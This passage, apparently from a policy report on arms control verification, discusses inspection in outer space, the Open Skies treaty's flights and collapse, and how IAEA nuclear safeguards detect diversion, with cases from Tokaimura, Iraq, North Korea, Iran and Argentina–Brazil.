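American officials did not seek more inspection in outer space because they decided that their own intelligence could police the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The declassified intelligence reports that Vaynman and Volpe examined show little worry about confusing a scientific satellite with one that carried a nuclear weapon. Military and civilian satellites looked different, came out of different programmes and behaved differently once launched. A 1966 report on Soviet "bombs in orbit" concluded that "it would be extremely difficult to conceal such a program".

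This judgement depended on the satellites of the 1960s. During the 1970s, American and Soviet satellites increasingly did both military and civilian work from similar orbits. Both countries also built space stations, and the United States developed the Space Shuttle. Crews learned to dock with other craft, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. A 1982 CIA assessment warned that the Mir space station, which Moscow presented as peaceful, would give the Soviet military cover for research on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet officials feared that the Shuttle might attack their satellites or drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow.

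Inspection would also have exposed more than before. Satellites had once done a few specialised jobs, but by the early 1980s American forces used them for surveillance and precision strikes, Soviet forces relied on them for navigation and targeting, and shipping companies and surveyors bought commercial satellite services. In the previous section's terms, satellites had become both harder to distinguish and more integrated.

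### Three attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons

The superpowers tried three times to limit weapons that destroy satellites. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter's administration sought a verifiable ban, although its officials recognised that checking one "would be extremely difficult". Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans said they would never use it as a weapon but could not devise a way for Moscow to confirm this. They also worried that Soviet satellites might hide weapons. The talks had stalled before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

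Moscow made new proposals in 1981 and 1982, and Secretary of State George Shultz turned them down because of verification problems. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was "impossible to verify" because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It said inspections might help in principle, but could reveal so much about American military and civilian space systems that the risk was unacceptable.

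A third round, from 1987 to 1989, failed for the same reasons. American officials stressed the importance of on-site inspection and international observers, but would not accept the security risks these posed to their own space systems. In the same years, the two governments were designing detailed missile inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe attribute all three failures mainly to the technology. Their best evidence is that in June 1979 the same two governments signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles and bombers, while making little progress on satellites. A general breakdown in relations would not explain why only one set of talks succeeded.

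The evidence is weaker for the 1980s. The United States was building its own anti-satellite missile and used it to destroy an old American satellite in 1985. Officials who wanted to keep that weapon had a reason to emphasise verification problems, even if the problems were real. The archives record what officials said about verification but cannot show whether those officials would have accepted a ban that was easy to check.

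A later approach restricted weapons tests, which avoided the question of what a satellite is for. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, five months after a Russian test had scattered debris through low orbit. Other countries can observe such a test from the ground because radar can track the debris. But the promise covers only destructive tests, so a country can still keep a weapon that it does not test in this way.

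### The suspected Russian nuclear weapon

In February 2024 the White House said Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would break the Outer Space Treaty if put in orbit. American officials later said they meant a satellite carrying a nuclear device. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable large numbers of satellites, whoever owned them. President Vladimir Putin denied that Russia had such a plan.

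That April the United States and Japan asked the United Nations Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and to urge states not to develop them. Thirteen of the 15 members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russian diplomats argued that the Council should call for a ban on all weapons in space. Their own text failed in May, with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention. The United States had long objected that nobody could verify such a broad ban.

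American officials also pointed to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 kilometres up. Russia said it was testing equipment under high radiation. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, replied that the radiation there was not strong enough for the testing Russia described. In 2025, radar data from the tracking company LeoLabs suggested that the satellite was tumbling. Radar can measure how a satellite moves, but that isn't enough to determine whether Russia's account or the American one is correct.

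The officials who relied on intelligence in the 1960s were partly right, since Washington appears to have learned of the project before Russia had deployed anything. But intelligence that convinces one government may not convince others, especially if publishing the evidence would reveal how it was obtained. The wording of the ban is another difficulty, because Article IV forbids placing a nuclear weapon in orbit but not building or preparing one on the ground.

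Inspectors could look for a warhead before launch, but they would have to enter a military launch site and examine a satellite that might carry other secrets. After launch, the inspecting country would have to send a spacecraft close to the satellite, and the owner could not easily tell that approach from the start of an attack.

Both treaties date from a time when their members had little to lose by granting access, but only the Antarctic negotiators secured a right of entry to everything. When satellite receivers with military uses later appeared at polar stations, other governments could at least inspect them. The outer space negotiators relied on a difference between military and civilian satellites that lasted only a few years. By the time Washington decided that it would need inspectors, both sides had too much to lose by letting them in.

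## What did the Open Skies flights achieve, and why did the two largest members leave?

The Treaty on Open Skies let members inspect each other's homelands from the air, whereas Antarctic inspectors never had to enter a rival's homeland. From 2002, the United States and Russia could each send aircraft with cameras to photograph any part of the other country. Both had left the treaty by the end of 2021.

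President Dwight Eisenhower proposed mutual aerial inspection at a summit in Geneva in July 1955. He wanted to guard against "a great surprise attack", as quoted in *20 years of Open Skies* by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which hosts the treaty's meetings. The Soviet Union refused, treating the idea as a plan for spying. Secrecy about its bases and factories would help protect it in a war, while the United States, a more open country, had less to lose from the exchange.

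President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in May 1989. By then the two countries had been photographing each other from orbit for more than 25 years, so cameras on aircraft would expose fewer secrets. Governments signed the treaty in March 1992, but it took effect only in January 2002, after Russia ratified it under Vladimir Putin, according to SWP, a German research institute. Membership eventually reached 34 states.

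### One flight, step by step

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) sets out the steps that, for example, an American team had to follow to fly over Russia.

The team first needed a place in the annual quota. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, Russia and Belarus shared a quota of 42, seven medium-sized countries had 12 each, and Portugal had two. No member could fly more missions than it had to accept, which kept the burden reciprocal. None could use more than half of another member's quota, so no rival could take every flight over a country.

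The Americans then gave Russia at least 72 hours' notice before landing there, and told every other member at the same time. The notice named the aircraft, the crew and the approximate distance, but not the route. Russia had to acknowledge it within 24 hours, and could insist in its reply on supplying the aircraft itself. If the Americans brought their own, Russian officials checked on landing that its cameras were still covered. Crews could remove the covers only from outside the aircraft, so nobody could take pictures on the way in. The Russians could also inspect the aircraft for hidden equipment that the treaty banned, such as devices for recording radio signals.

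The Americans handed over their route at the airfield. Russia had four hours to accept it or propose changes, and the flight could begin 24 hours after the team submitted the plan. The whole visit had to end within 96 hours. This schedule gave Russia time to clear other air traffic but little time to move large forces out of sight. Russia could ask for changes because of bad weather, an unusable airfield or a route that broke the rules. It could not use these reasons to hide any point on its territory, even in airspace it normally closed to aircraft.

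Russian monitors flew on the aircraft, including one at each sensor station. The pilot had to follow the agreed route and could not circle over a target. Camera resolution on the ground could be no finer than 30 centimetres, so two objects closer together than that would blur into one. A crew with a sharper camera had to fly higher. The limit let analysts recognise types of military vehicle but hid finer details of the equipment. The negotiators restricted the camera instead of having hosts shroud sensitive objects, as in managed access, so the host did not need to close the site.

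Every sensor also had to be of a type that all members could buy, and any member could help certify it. After the flight, both sides watched the crew seal the film. The host could have a copy, and so could any other member that asked. A country without satellites could therefore study the same pictures as the United States, and neither side could easily doctor them because the other held a copy. Secret satellite images rarely offer that advantage, as the dispute over Russia's suspected nuclear satellite shows.

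### Fifteen hundred flights

Members had completed 1,517 flights by May 2020, according to 16 retired military commanders and defence ministers in a statement organised by the European Leadership Network, a think tank. The group, which was campaigning to save the treaty, credited the flights with building trust. The number of flights cannot confirm that, but it does show that the procedure worked routinely for 18 years.

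Small states probably gained the most. The OSCE reports that the vast majority of members had no observation equipment of their own, but they could borrow an aircraft, join another country's mission or request its pictures. Almost a third of all flights went over Russia and Belarus.

The flights' most important use in a crisis came in 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea. Western countries made about twenty flights over the Russian region bordering Ukraine between April and July, according to BITS (2018), a Berlin research centre. Russia let foreign aircraft photograph a sensitive area during its worst confrontation with the West since the Cold War. The flights did not stop the fighting, and none covered Crimea or the war zones in eastern Ukraine, where observers most needed evidence.

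Ukraine still valued the flights. In 2020 its foreign ministry called aerial monitoring and exchanges with partners "an important source of information" for countering Russian aggression, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine to continue to participate in Treaty on Open Skies*.

### Kaliningrad, Georgia and American infrastructure

In 2014 a Polish aircraft flew back and forth over Kaliningrad, a heavily militarised Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. The Wilson Quarterly (2021) says the route was allegedly unusually long. Russia said the flight had endangered civilian aircraft, and it limited later flights there to 500 kilometres.

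Other members called Russia's limit on flights over Kaliningrad a violation, and the treaty's text supports them. It allows flights of up to 5,000 kilometres from Kubinka airfield, near Moscow, and sets shorter limits for some outlying territories, such as Denmark's Faroe Islands, but not for Kaliningrad. Russia replied that the treaty permitted its limit and that American restrictions over Alaska went further, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia Follows US in Withdrawal from Open Skies Treaty* reports.

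A second dispute concerned Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that broke away from Georgia. The treaty bars flights within ten kilometres of the border of any non-member country. Russia recognised the two regions as independent states in 2008, and from 2010 it used this rule to refuse flights along its border with them. Most governments consider the regions part of Georgia, which was a member, so in their view the rule did not apply.

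Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian flights over its territory. In 2018 it refused to support any distribution of quotas that included a Russian flight over Georgia, and no regular quota flights took place anywhere that year. Under the treaty, the previous year's distribution carries over when members cannot agree on a state's quota, but this rule did not prevent the stoppage.

In 2017 the United States retaliated against Russia by limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and ending overnight accommodation at two air bases that Russian crews used. Russia then reduced the number of airfields open to American aircraft (Davis, *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, in SIPRI's yearbook). In 2019 Russia refused a joint American and Canadian flight over a military exercise. It cited safety and said the United States had turned down another time slot.

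American officials also worried about what Russian cameras recorded. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in May 2020 that Moscow appeared to be using the images to help target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with conventional missiles. This is a simple example of the transparency-security trade-off, because a photograph that shows no troops gathering may also show the layout of a power station.

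The flights probably added little to this danger. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that favours arms control, points out that companies already sold satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, slightly sharper than the treaty allowed. American monitors also knew exactly what Russia had photographed, which they would not have known if Russia had used a satellite.

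### Two withdrawals

The United States gave notice in May 2020 and left on 22 November. Pompeo said Washington might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. The State Department's compliance reports from 2005 to 2017 expressed serious concerns, but the public versions did not formally find Russia "in violation". The 2018 report, the first written entirely under President Donald Trump, did. By then the restriction along the Georgian border was eight years old, so a new breach cannot fully explain the change.

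Twelve European governments shared the American concerns about Russia but regretted the US withdrawal and promised to keep flying. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions* quotes the German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, calling the decision "wrong". NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, blamed Russia's restrictions for undermining the treaty. The retired commanders had warned that Russia would still be able to photograph American forces in Europe, while American aircraft could no longer fly over Russia.

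Russia denied any violation and objected that it could no longer fly over the United States, while America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass the pictures to Washington. In November 2020 Moscow demanded that the allies promise in writing not to share the pictures and to allow flights over American bases on their territory. In late December it gave them until 1 January to make these commitments legally binding. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

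The treaty already allowed only members to use the images, and only for the treaty's purposes. Russia wanted a stronger promise, but even a signed one would have been hard to check because nobody was monitoring what NATO governments shared with one another.

Joe Biden had condemned the American withdrawal as a candidate. To rejoin the treaty as president, he would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a contested legal way around it. In March 2021 the State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty "that Russia continues to violate" would send the wrong message, and in May it told Moscow that the United States would stay out. The Kremlin said the American exit had "seriously upset the balance of interests" (Arms Control Association, *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*). Russia left on 18 December 2021, two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

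### The treaty in 2026

The treaty remains in force among 32 states, including Ukraine and Belarus. Belarus decided to stay, although it has no observation aircraft or trained staff of its own. According to *MFA* (2025), a report from the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, the two withdrawals cut the area the treaty covers by 80%.

The remaining members still hold practice flights. Germany took part in twelve multinational observation and training flights in 2025 and lent its Airbus A319 to partners, according to the German government's annual arms control report, *Jahresbericht Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025* (2026). A review conference met in Vienna that October. These activities keep crews trained and the legal framework in place, but the flights cannot cover Russia, the country most members want to watch. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, predicted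 in January 2021 that without Russia the treaty would have only a symbolic function.

### Did satellites make the flights redundant?

The United States could use spy satellites instead of the flights, so it lost less by leaving than its allies would have. But its satellites were already better than the treaty's cameras when it signed in 1992, so their quality alone cannot explain why it withdrew 28 years later. Germany and Russia both bought new aircraft for the flights, and the United States had budgeted for two more before it left.

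Aircraft also had advantages over satellites, which follow fixed orbits, can have their view blocked by clouds, and were available to few members. Armed forces still use aircraft to watch their rivals. In August 2026, for example, NATO flew a group of reconnaissance and electronic warfare aircraft along the Kaliningrad border (Altman, 2026, *EA-37B Flew Along Kaliningrad Border As Part Of “Specialized” Recon, EW Flight*). The comparison is imperfect because such aircraft can gather radio signals, which Open Skies crews could not, but the flight suggests that satellites have not replaced aircraft.

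The idea that satellites had made the flights redundant explains Russia's exit even less well. In late 2020, before it began to withdraw, Russia was still trying to secure flights over American bases in Europe, which it would hardly have done if the flights had become worthless.

### Breaches without a remedy

The treaty gave members no good way to respond to a partial breach. They could complain to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, but it acts only if no treaty member objects, so an accused government could block any decision against it. If a host demanded an unacceptable change to a route, the observers could cancel the flight without losing it from their quota, but they could not make the host withdraw the demand. The Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the US Congress, noted that the United States had raised its complaints in the commission "without resolution".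 The United States could then only retaliate or leave, and its retaliation in 2017 led to more Russian restrictions.

This explains the decline better than satellites do, but it does not make the American exit inevitable. Davis finds that the commission resolved most disagreements, and that no other member thought the Russian breaches serious enough to endanger the treaty. In February 2020 Russia allowed Estonia, Lithuania and the United States to fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, slightly more than the limit it had set. Three months later, the United States gave notice of withdrawal. The decision also reflected the politics of an administration that had already left two other arms control agreements.

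An agreed penalty might have helped over Kaliningrad, where the dispute was about how far flights could go. It could hardly have settled the dispute on the Georgian border, because members could not apply the ten-kilometre rule without agreeing whether Abkhazia and South Ossetia were independent states.

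## How do nuclear safeguards detect diversion, and what have they missed?

Photographs from an Open Skies flight would not show how much plutonium was inside a nuclear plant. To find out, inspectors have to enter the plant and compare its stock with its records. The American officials who first studied this approach, in 1946, concluded that governments could not rely on it.

### A plan to own the mines

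That year Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, led a committee on the control of atomic energy. Its technical advisers, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, worked under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. They first tried to design an inspection system. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that the technology ruled out "any reasonable reliance upon inspection as the primary safeguard" while each nation ran its own atomic industry. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, so a country could lawfully do much of the work towards a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess its intentions.

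The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the most dangerous plants. A country that opened its own uranium mine would then be in violation, and nobody would need to prove what the uranium was for. The plan was meant to give other nations enough warning to act. In the letter that accompanied the report, Acheson's committee said it preferred such an authority to an agency with "merely police-like powers".

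In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, adding penalties for violators that no government could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the American weapons destroyed first. It vetoed the Baruch Plan, and each country kept its own atomic industry.

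### The later bargain

The IAEA, founded in 1957, therefore had to work with the arrangement that Acheson's advisers had thought unsafe. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They may keep civilian nuclear power, but they must declare all their nuclear material and accept IAEA safeguards on it.

The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, have much lighter duties than its other members. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA checks only selected facilities in these five countries, and their governments may withdraw material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept checks on particular facilities and materials. Safeguards are mainly used to check states that have promised to have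 no nuclear weapons, and they do not limit the arsenals of states that have them.

Inspected states also had some protection. Teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) quote rules that require inspectors to guard industrial secrets, visit no more often than necessary and avoid delaying a plant's work. A state may also reject individual inspectors. Governments could tolerate the remaining exposure because nuclear technology has, in Vaynman and Volpe's terms, low integration.

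### How inspectors balance the books

The basic unit of safeguards is the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It allows for losses during manufacture, so it is larger than the amount in the finished weapon. The IAEA sets the quantities in the table below. The deadlines come from *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005), a paper by a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group.

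| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separated from used fuel | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg, or about two fuel assemblies from a common type of reactor | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

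Plant operators count and measure their material at regular intervals, and inspectors check a sample of the results. They then calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 590 kg left. The balance is 10 kg short, which is more than one significant quantity. Someone may have taken the plutonium, but it may also be stuck inside the pipes, or the instruments may be slightly wrong.

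At a plant this size, instrument error alone could easily explain the gap. If the 8,000 kg is measured with an uncertainty of 1%, the balance has an uncertainty of about 80 kg. Even if nothing is missing, the balance will be more than 80 kg above or below zero about one year in three.

Inspectors must decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. To keep false alarms to the IAEA's recommended 5%, they would set the threshold at 1.65 times the uncertainty, or 132 kg. A loss of exactly 132 kg would raise the alarm only half the time, because errors are as likely to shrink the apparent gap as to widen it. To detect a loss 95% of the time, inspectors would need it to be at least twice the threshold, or about 264 kg (33 significant quantities).

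If a state took 8 kg from this plant, the alarm would sound about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if it took nothing. Lowering the alarm threshold to 8 kg would not help, because inspectors would then raise a false alarm in almost half of the years when nothing was taken.

Lyman cites a similar calculation from 1990 by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Miller estimated that annual accounts at Japan's Rokkasho plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, could reliably detect only losses above 246 kg. The IAEA had adopted a looser target based on this kind of estimate, but left it out of its 1991 criteria. Some saw the omission as a return to a stricter standard. Lyman suggests it could also have hidden how poorly the accounts performed.

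### Frequent balances, seals and cameras

A plant can narrow the gap by balancing its plutonium accounts more often. With monthly balances, the plant in the example would account for about 667 kg at a time, with an uncertainty of about 7 kg. Inspectors could then reliably detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg. These figures leave out the additional error that comes in practice from measuring the plutonium still in tanks and pipes.

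Frequent balances are less useful against a state that takes a little each month. If the measurement errors are random, they partly cancel over the year, and inspectors could detect a total loss of about 76 kg. If an instrument always reads 1% too high, the errors do not cancel, and the detectable loss stays at 264 kg. More frequent balances also produce more false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 5% per balance, monthly balances would produce one about every 20 months.

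Seals and cameras monitor the ways material could leave. Once inspectors have measured a container of plutonium, they seal it, and as long as the seal is intact they can rely on the old measurement. Cameras record whether anyone has opened a vault or moved a cask between visits. Seals and cameras would therefore reveal a theft of 8 kg from a sealed vault, even though the plant's annual balance would not. Seals work well for finished fuel and stored containers, but inspectors cannot seal a liquid that has to keep flowing through a plant.

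Inspectors also compare each plant with its declared design, partly to look for pipes or rooms that could be used to divert material. The IAEA lists several ways an operator might hide a diversion, such as falsifying shipping records, substituting dummy fuel assemblies, or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave. The operator might also take so little that the loss falls within the measurement error.

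### Gaps at real plants

By 1994, the operator of a fuel plant at Tokaimura, Japan, could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. The operator believed that powder had collected inside the sealed boxes where staff handled it, but the instrument built to measure this residue had an uncertainty of about 15%. The IAEA could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb and wanted the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public. After spending $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, the operator announced in November 1996 that the unaccounted-for amount was below 10 kg.

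At Britain's Thorp plant, a broken pipe leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing about 190 kg of plutonium, onto the floor of a closed chamber. The plant's accountants noticed a discrepancy only after eight months, and staff needed another month to confirm the leak. The accountants did better than the safety indicators, several of which were faulty, but still took far longer than the one-month goal. Four years earlier, the operator and European inspectors had called the plant's near-real-time accounting "fully operational".

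Neither case involved theft, but both are useful tests because large amounts of plutonium really had gone missing inside plants whose operators wanted to find it. Lyman faults the IAEA for letting such discrepancies stay unresolved for years without treating them as possible violations. A state that did steal plutonium could use the same explanations to delay an investigation.

### Iraq and the undeclared sites

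Accounting can reveal a loss only of material that inspectors know about. Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material, most of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme within months. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as an inspection team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. Iraq's defeat gave the inspectors an advantage, and defectors and intelligence agencies helped them decide where to look.

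In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 so that it could check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could make some changes under its existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority, which it sought through the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the protocol report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material.

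The protocol is voluntary. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) and the project's earlier reports are Japanese surveys of nuclear policy. One year's results list 72 countries for which the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. The agency was still studying whether another 60 countries with the protocol had undeclared activities. For 45 countries without it, the agency concluded only that declared material was in peaceful use.

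The stronger conclusion still depends on finding no sign of a secret programme, which does not prove that none exists. Lyman notes that the IAEA's own head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee finding every secret site. Once the agency reaches the stronger conclusion, it may inspect a country's declared plants less often. This saves money, but Lyman objects that it weakens the accounts on which the rest of the system depends. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium, which could be diverted from a declared plant.

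### North Korea's waste

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. The country declared separating about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plant at Yongbyon and found that the plutonium and the waste did not match each other or the declaration.

Their method relied on the fact that one form of plutonium decays into another element, americium, at a known rate. Chemists remove the americium when they separate plutonium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago they separated it. The samples indicated several separations over several years. North Korea could therefore have had more plutonium than it had declared, although the samples alone could not show how much.

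American satellite photographs pointed to two hidden waste stores that might settle the question. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, its equivalent of a challenge inspection. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council in April.

The Security Council imposed no sanctions. Talks with the United States produced the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. Inspectors monitored the frozen plants for eight years but never resolved the original discrepancy. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of having a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in 2003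 and tested a bomb in 2006.

In North Korea, inspectors detected the problem within months of arriving. They had learned from Iraq to question declarations and use outside intelligence. But they still needed North Korea's permission to enter the waste stores, and governments had to decide what to do when it refused.

### Iran before and after the strikes

Inspectors missed the start of Iran's enrichment programme. An Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002, and the IAEA then confirmed that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006. The council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not.

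In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, compared with about 90% for a typical weapon. It also accepted monitoring of its uranium mines and of the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. This let the IAEA track both the material and the equipment, which made it harder to supply a secret plant. Wasil and colleagues record that the agency was still confirming Iran's compliance when the United States left the deal in 2018. The Trump administration objected, among other things, that the deal did not limit Iran's missiles. After the United States reimposed sanctions, Iran gradually broke the limits, and in 2021 it ended the extra monitoring and began enriching uranium to 60%.

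On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

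The agency also lost track of Iran's most sensitive uranium, which is enriched to 60%. Its last estimate of the stock, as of 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kg (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of even one within a month, but by late 2026 nobody outside Iran had checked the stock for 17 months.

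Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites in 2025, but not to the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further attacks on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would follow, but Iran's deputy foreign minister denied any plan to allow them, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

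The board referred Iran to the Security Council again on 9 September, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Two weeks later, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). His offer suggests Iran was also withholding access as a bargaining tool. At the board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said no technical obstacle remained. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

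Coe and Vaynman's trade-off could also explain Iran's refusal to admit inspectors. A report on which equipment and uranium had survived would help anyone planning another attack, so Iran would have a reason to refuse even if it had diverted nothing. Its refusal is therefore poor evidence of what happened to the uranium.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be working, but also ended the routine checks that had shown how much uranium Iran had. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judges that American and Israeli efforts to destroy the facilities and force Iran to negotiate away its programme have not succeeded so far.

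### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were rivals for years. Both began secret enrichment work under military rule, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. They use much the same accounting methods as the IAEA, which also inspects both countries and reaches its own conclusions.

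ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, was still operating in the mid-2020s, partly because Brazil and Argentina had begun to trust each other before they created it. They settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979. Civilian presidents replaced military rulers in both countries during the 1980s and then visited each other's enrichment plants. Mutual inspection made this improvement in relations harder to reverse, but it did not have to work between hostile states.

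Argentina and Brazil also had small nuclear industries with similar plants, so each gained about as much access as it gave. Both disliked the Non-Proliferation Treaty's special treatment of the nuclear powers, and a joint agency, ABACC, let them answer foreign suspicions on their own terms. They later joined the treaty, but neither has accepted the Additional Protocol. In 2011 the main nuclear exporting countries agreed to treat ABACC membership as a temporary substitute for the protocol, which gave both governments another reason to keep the agency.

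ABACC has also had to deal with industrial secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges it had hidden behind panels at its Resende plant. The two sides settled on a form of managed access. Inspectors could check the uranium entering and leaving the centrifuges and see more of the pipes around them, but not the centrifuges themselves. This let inspectors account for the uranium without revealing Brazil's design.

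It is hard to tell which of these conditions mattered most, because no other pair of rivals has copied the arrangement. ABACC has also never faced a crisis like those in North Korea or Iran, so its long life does not show that it could survive one.

### Warning without the power to stop

Critics say safeguards can detect a violation but cannot stop it. The IAEA cannot seize material or punish a state, but its board can refer a case to the Security Council. Unlike the Open Skies commission, the board decides by vote, so an accused state cannot block a finding against itself. However, any of the council's five permanent members can veto its response. Russia and China opposed the 2026 referral, and the Arms Control Association considered action by the council unlikely.

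Defenders reply that stopping violators was never the inspectors' job. An IAEA brochure describes the purpose of safeguards as early detection that lets the agency "alert the world", much like the danger signals Acheson's advisers wanted. By this standard, safeguards failed in Iraq, where the warning came after a war, and in Iran before 2002. They succeeded in North Korea, where governments had 13 years between the first referral and the first test. Diplomats used some of that time to freeze plutonium production, but they could not make the freeze last, so North Korea eventually got the bomb.

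The IAEA's detection goals do not always leave time to act. The agency aims to detect diversion of plutonium metal within a month, but it estimates that turning the metal into bomb parts takes seven to ten days, so inspectors could meet the goal and still find the parts finished. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's guidance that the two periods should roughly match.

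Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of detecting theft, as airport security does. More alarms would help only if inspectors could investigate them quickly. Airport staff can settle a false alarm in minutes by opening a bag, but settling one at Tokaimura took more than two years and $100 million. During that time, other governments could not be sure whether a bomb's worth of plutonium was missing.

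Baker finds no known major failure in states that accepted both full safeguards and the Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, but few states are known to have tried to cheat under those rules, and a successful secret programme would not appear in the record. Safeguards also make cheating slower and more expensive. A state that cannot take material from a monitored plant without risking detection has to build a secret supply chain, and each mine, workshop or purchase gives foreign intelligence agencies another chance to discover it.

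## How did Washington and Moscow check each other's missiles and bombs?

Washington and Moscow have had to check each other's arsenals themselves because the IAEA does not police them. Starting in the 1980s, they found workable ways to count each other's missiles and bombers and to measure each other's nuclear tests. Scientists also worked out how to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead without revealing its design, but no treaty has used their methods.

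### Turning a missile into something inspectors could count

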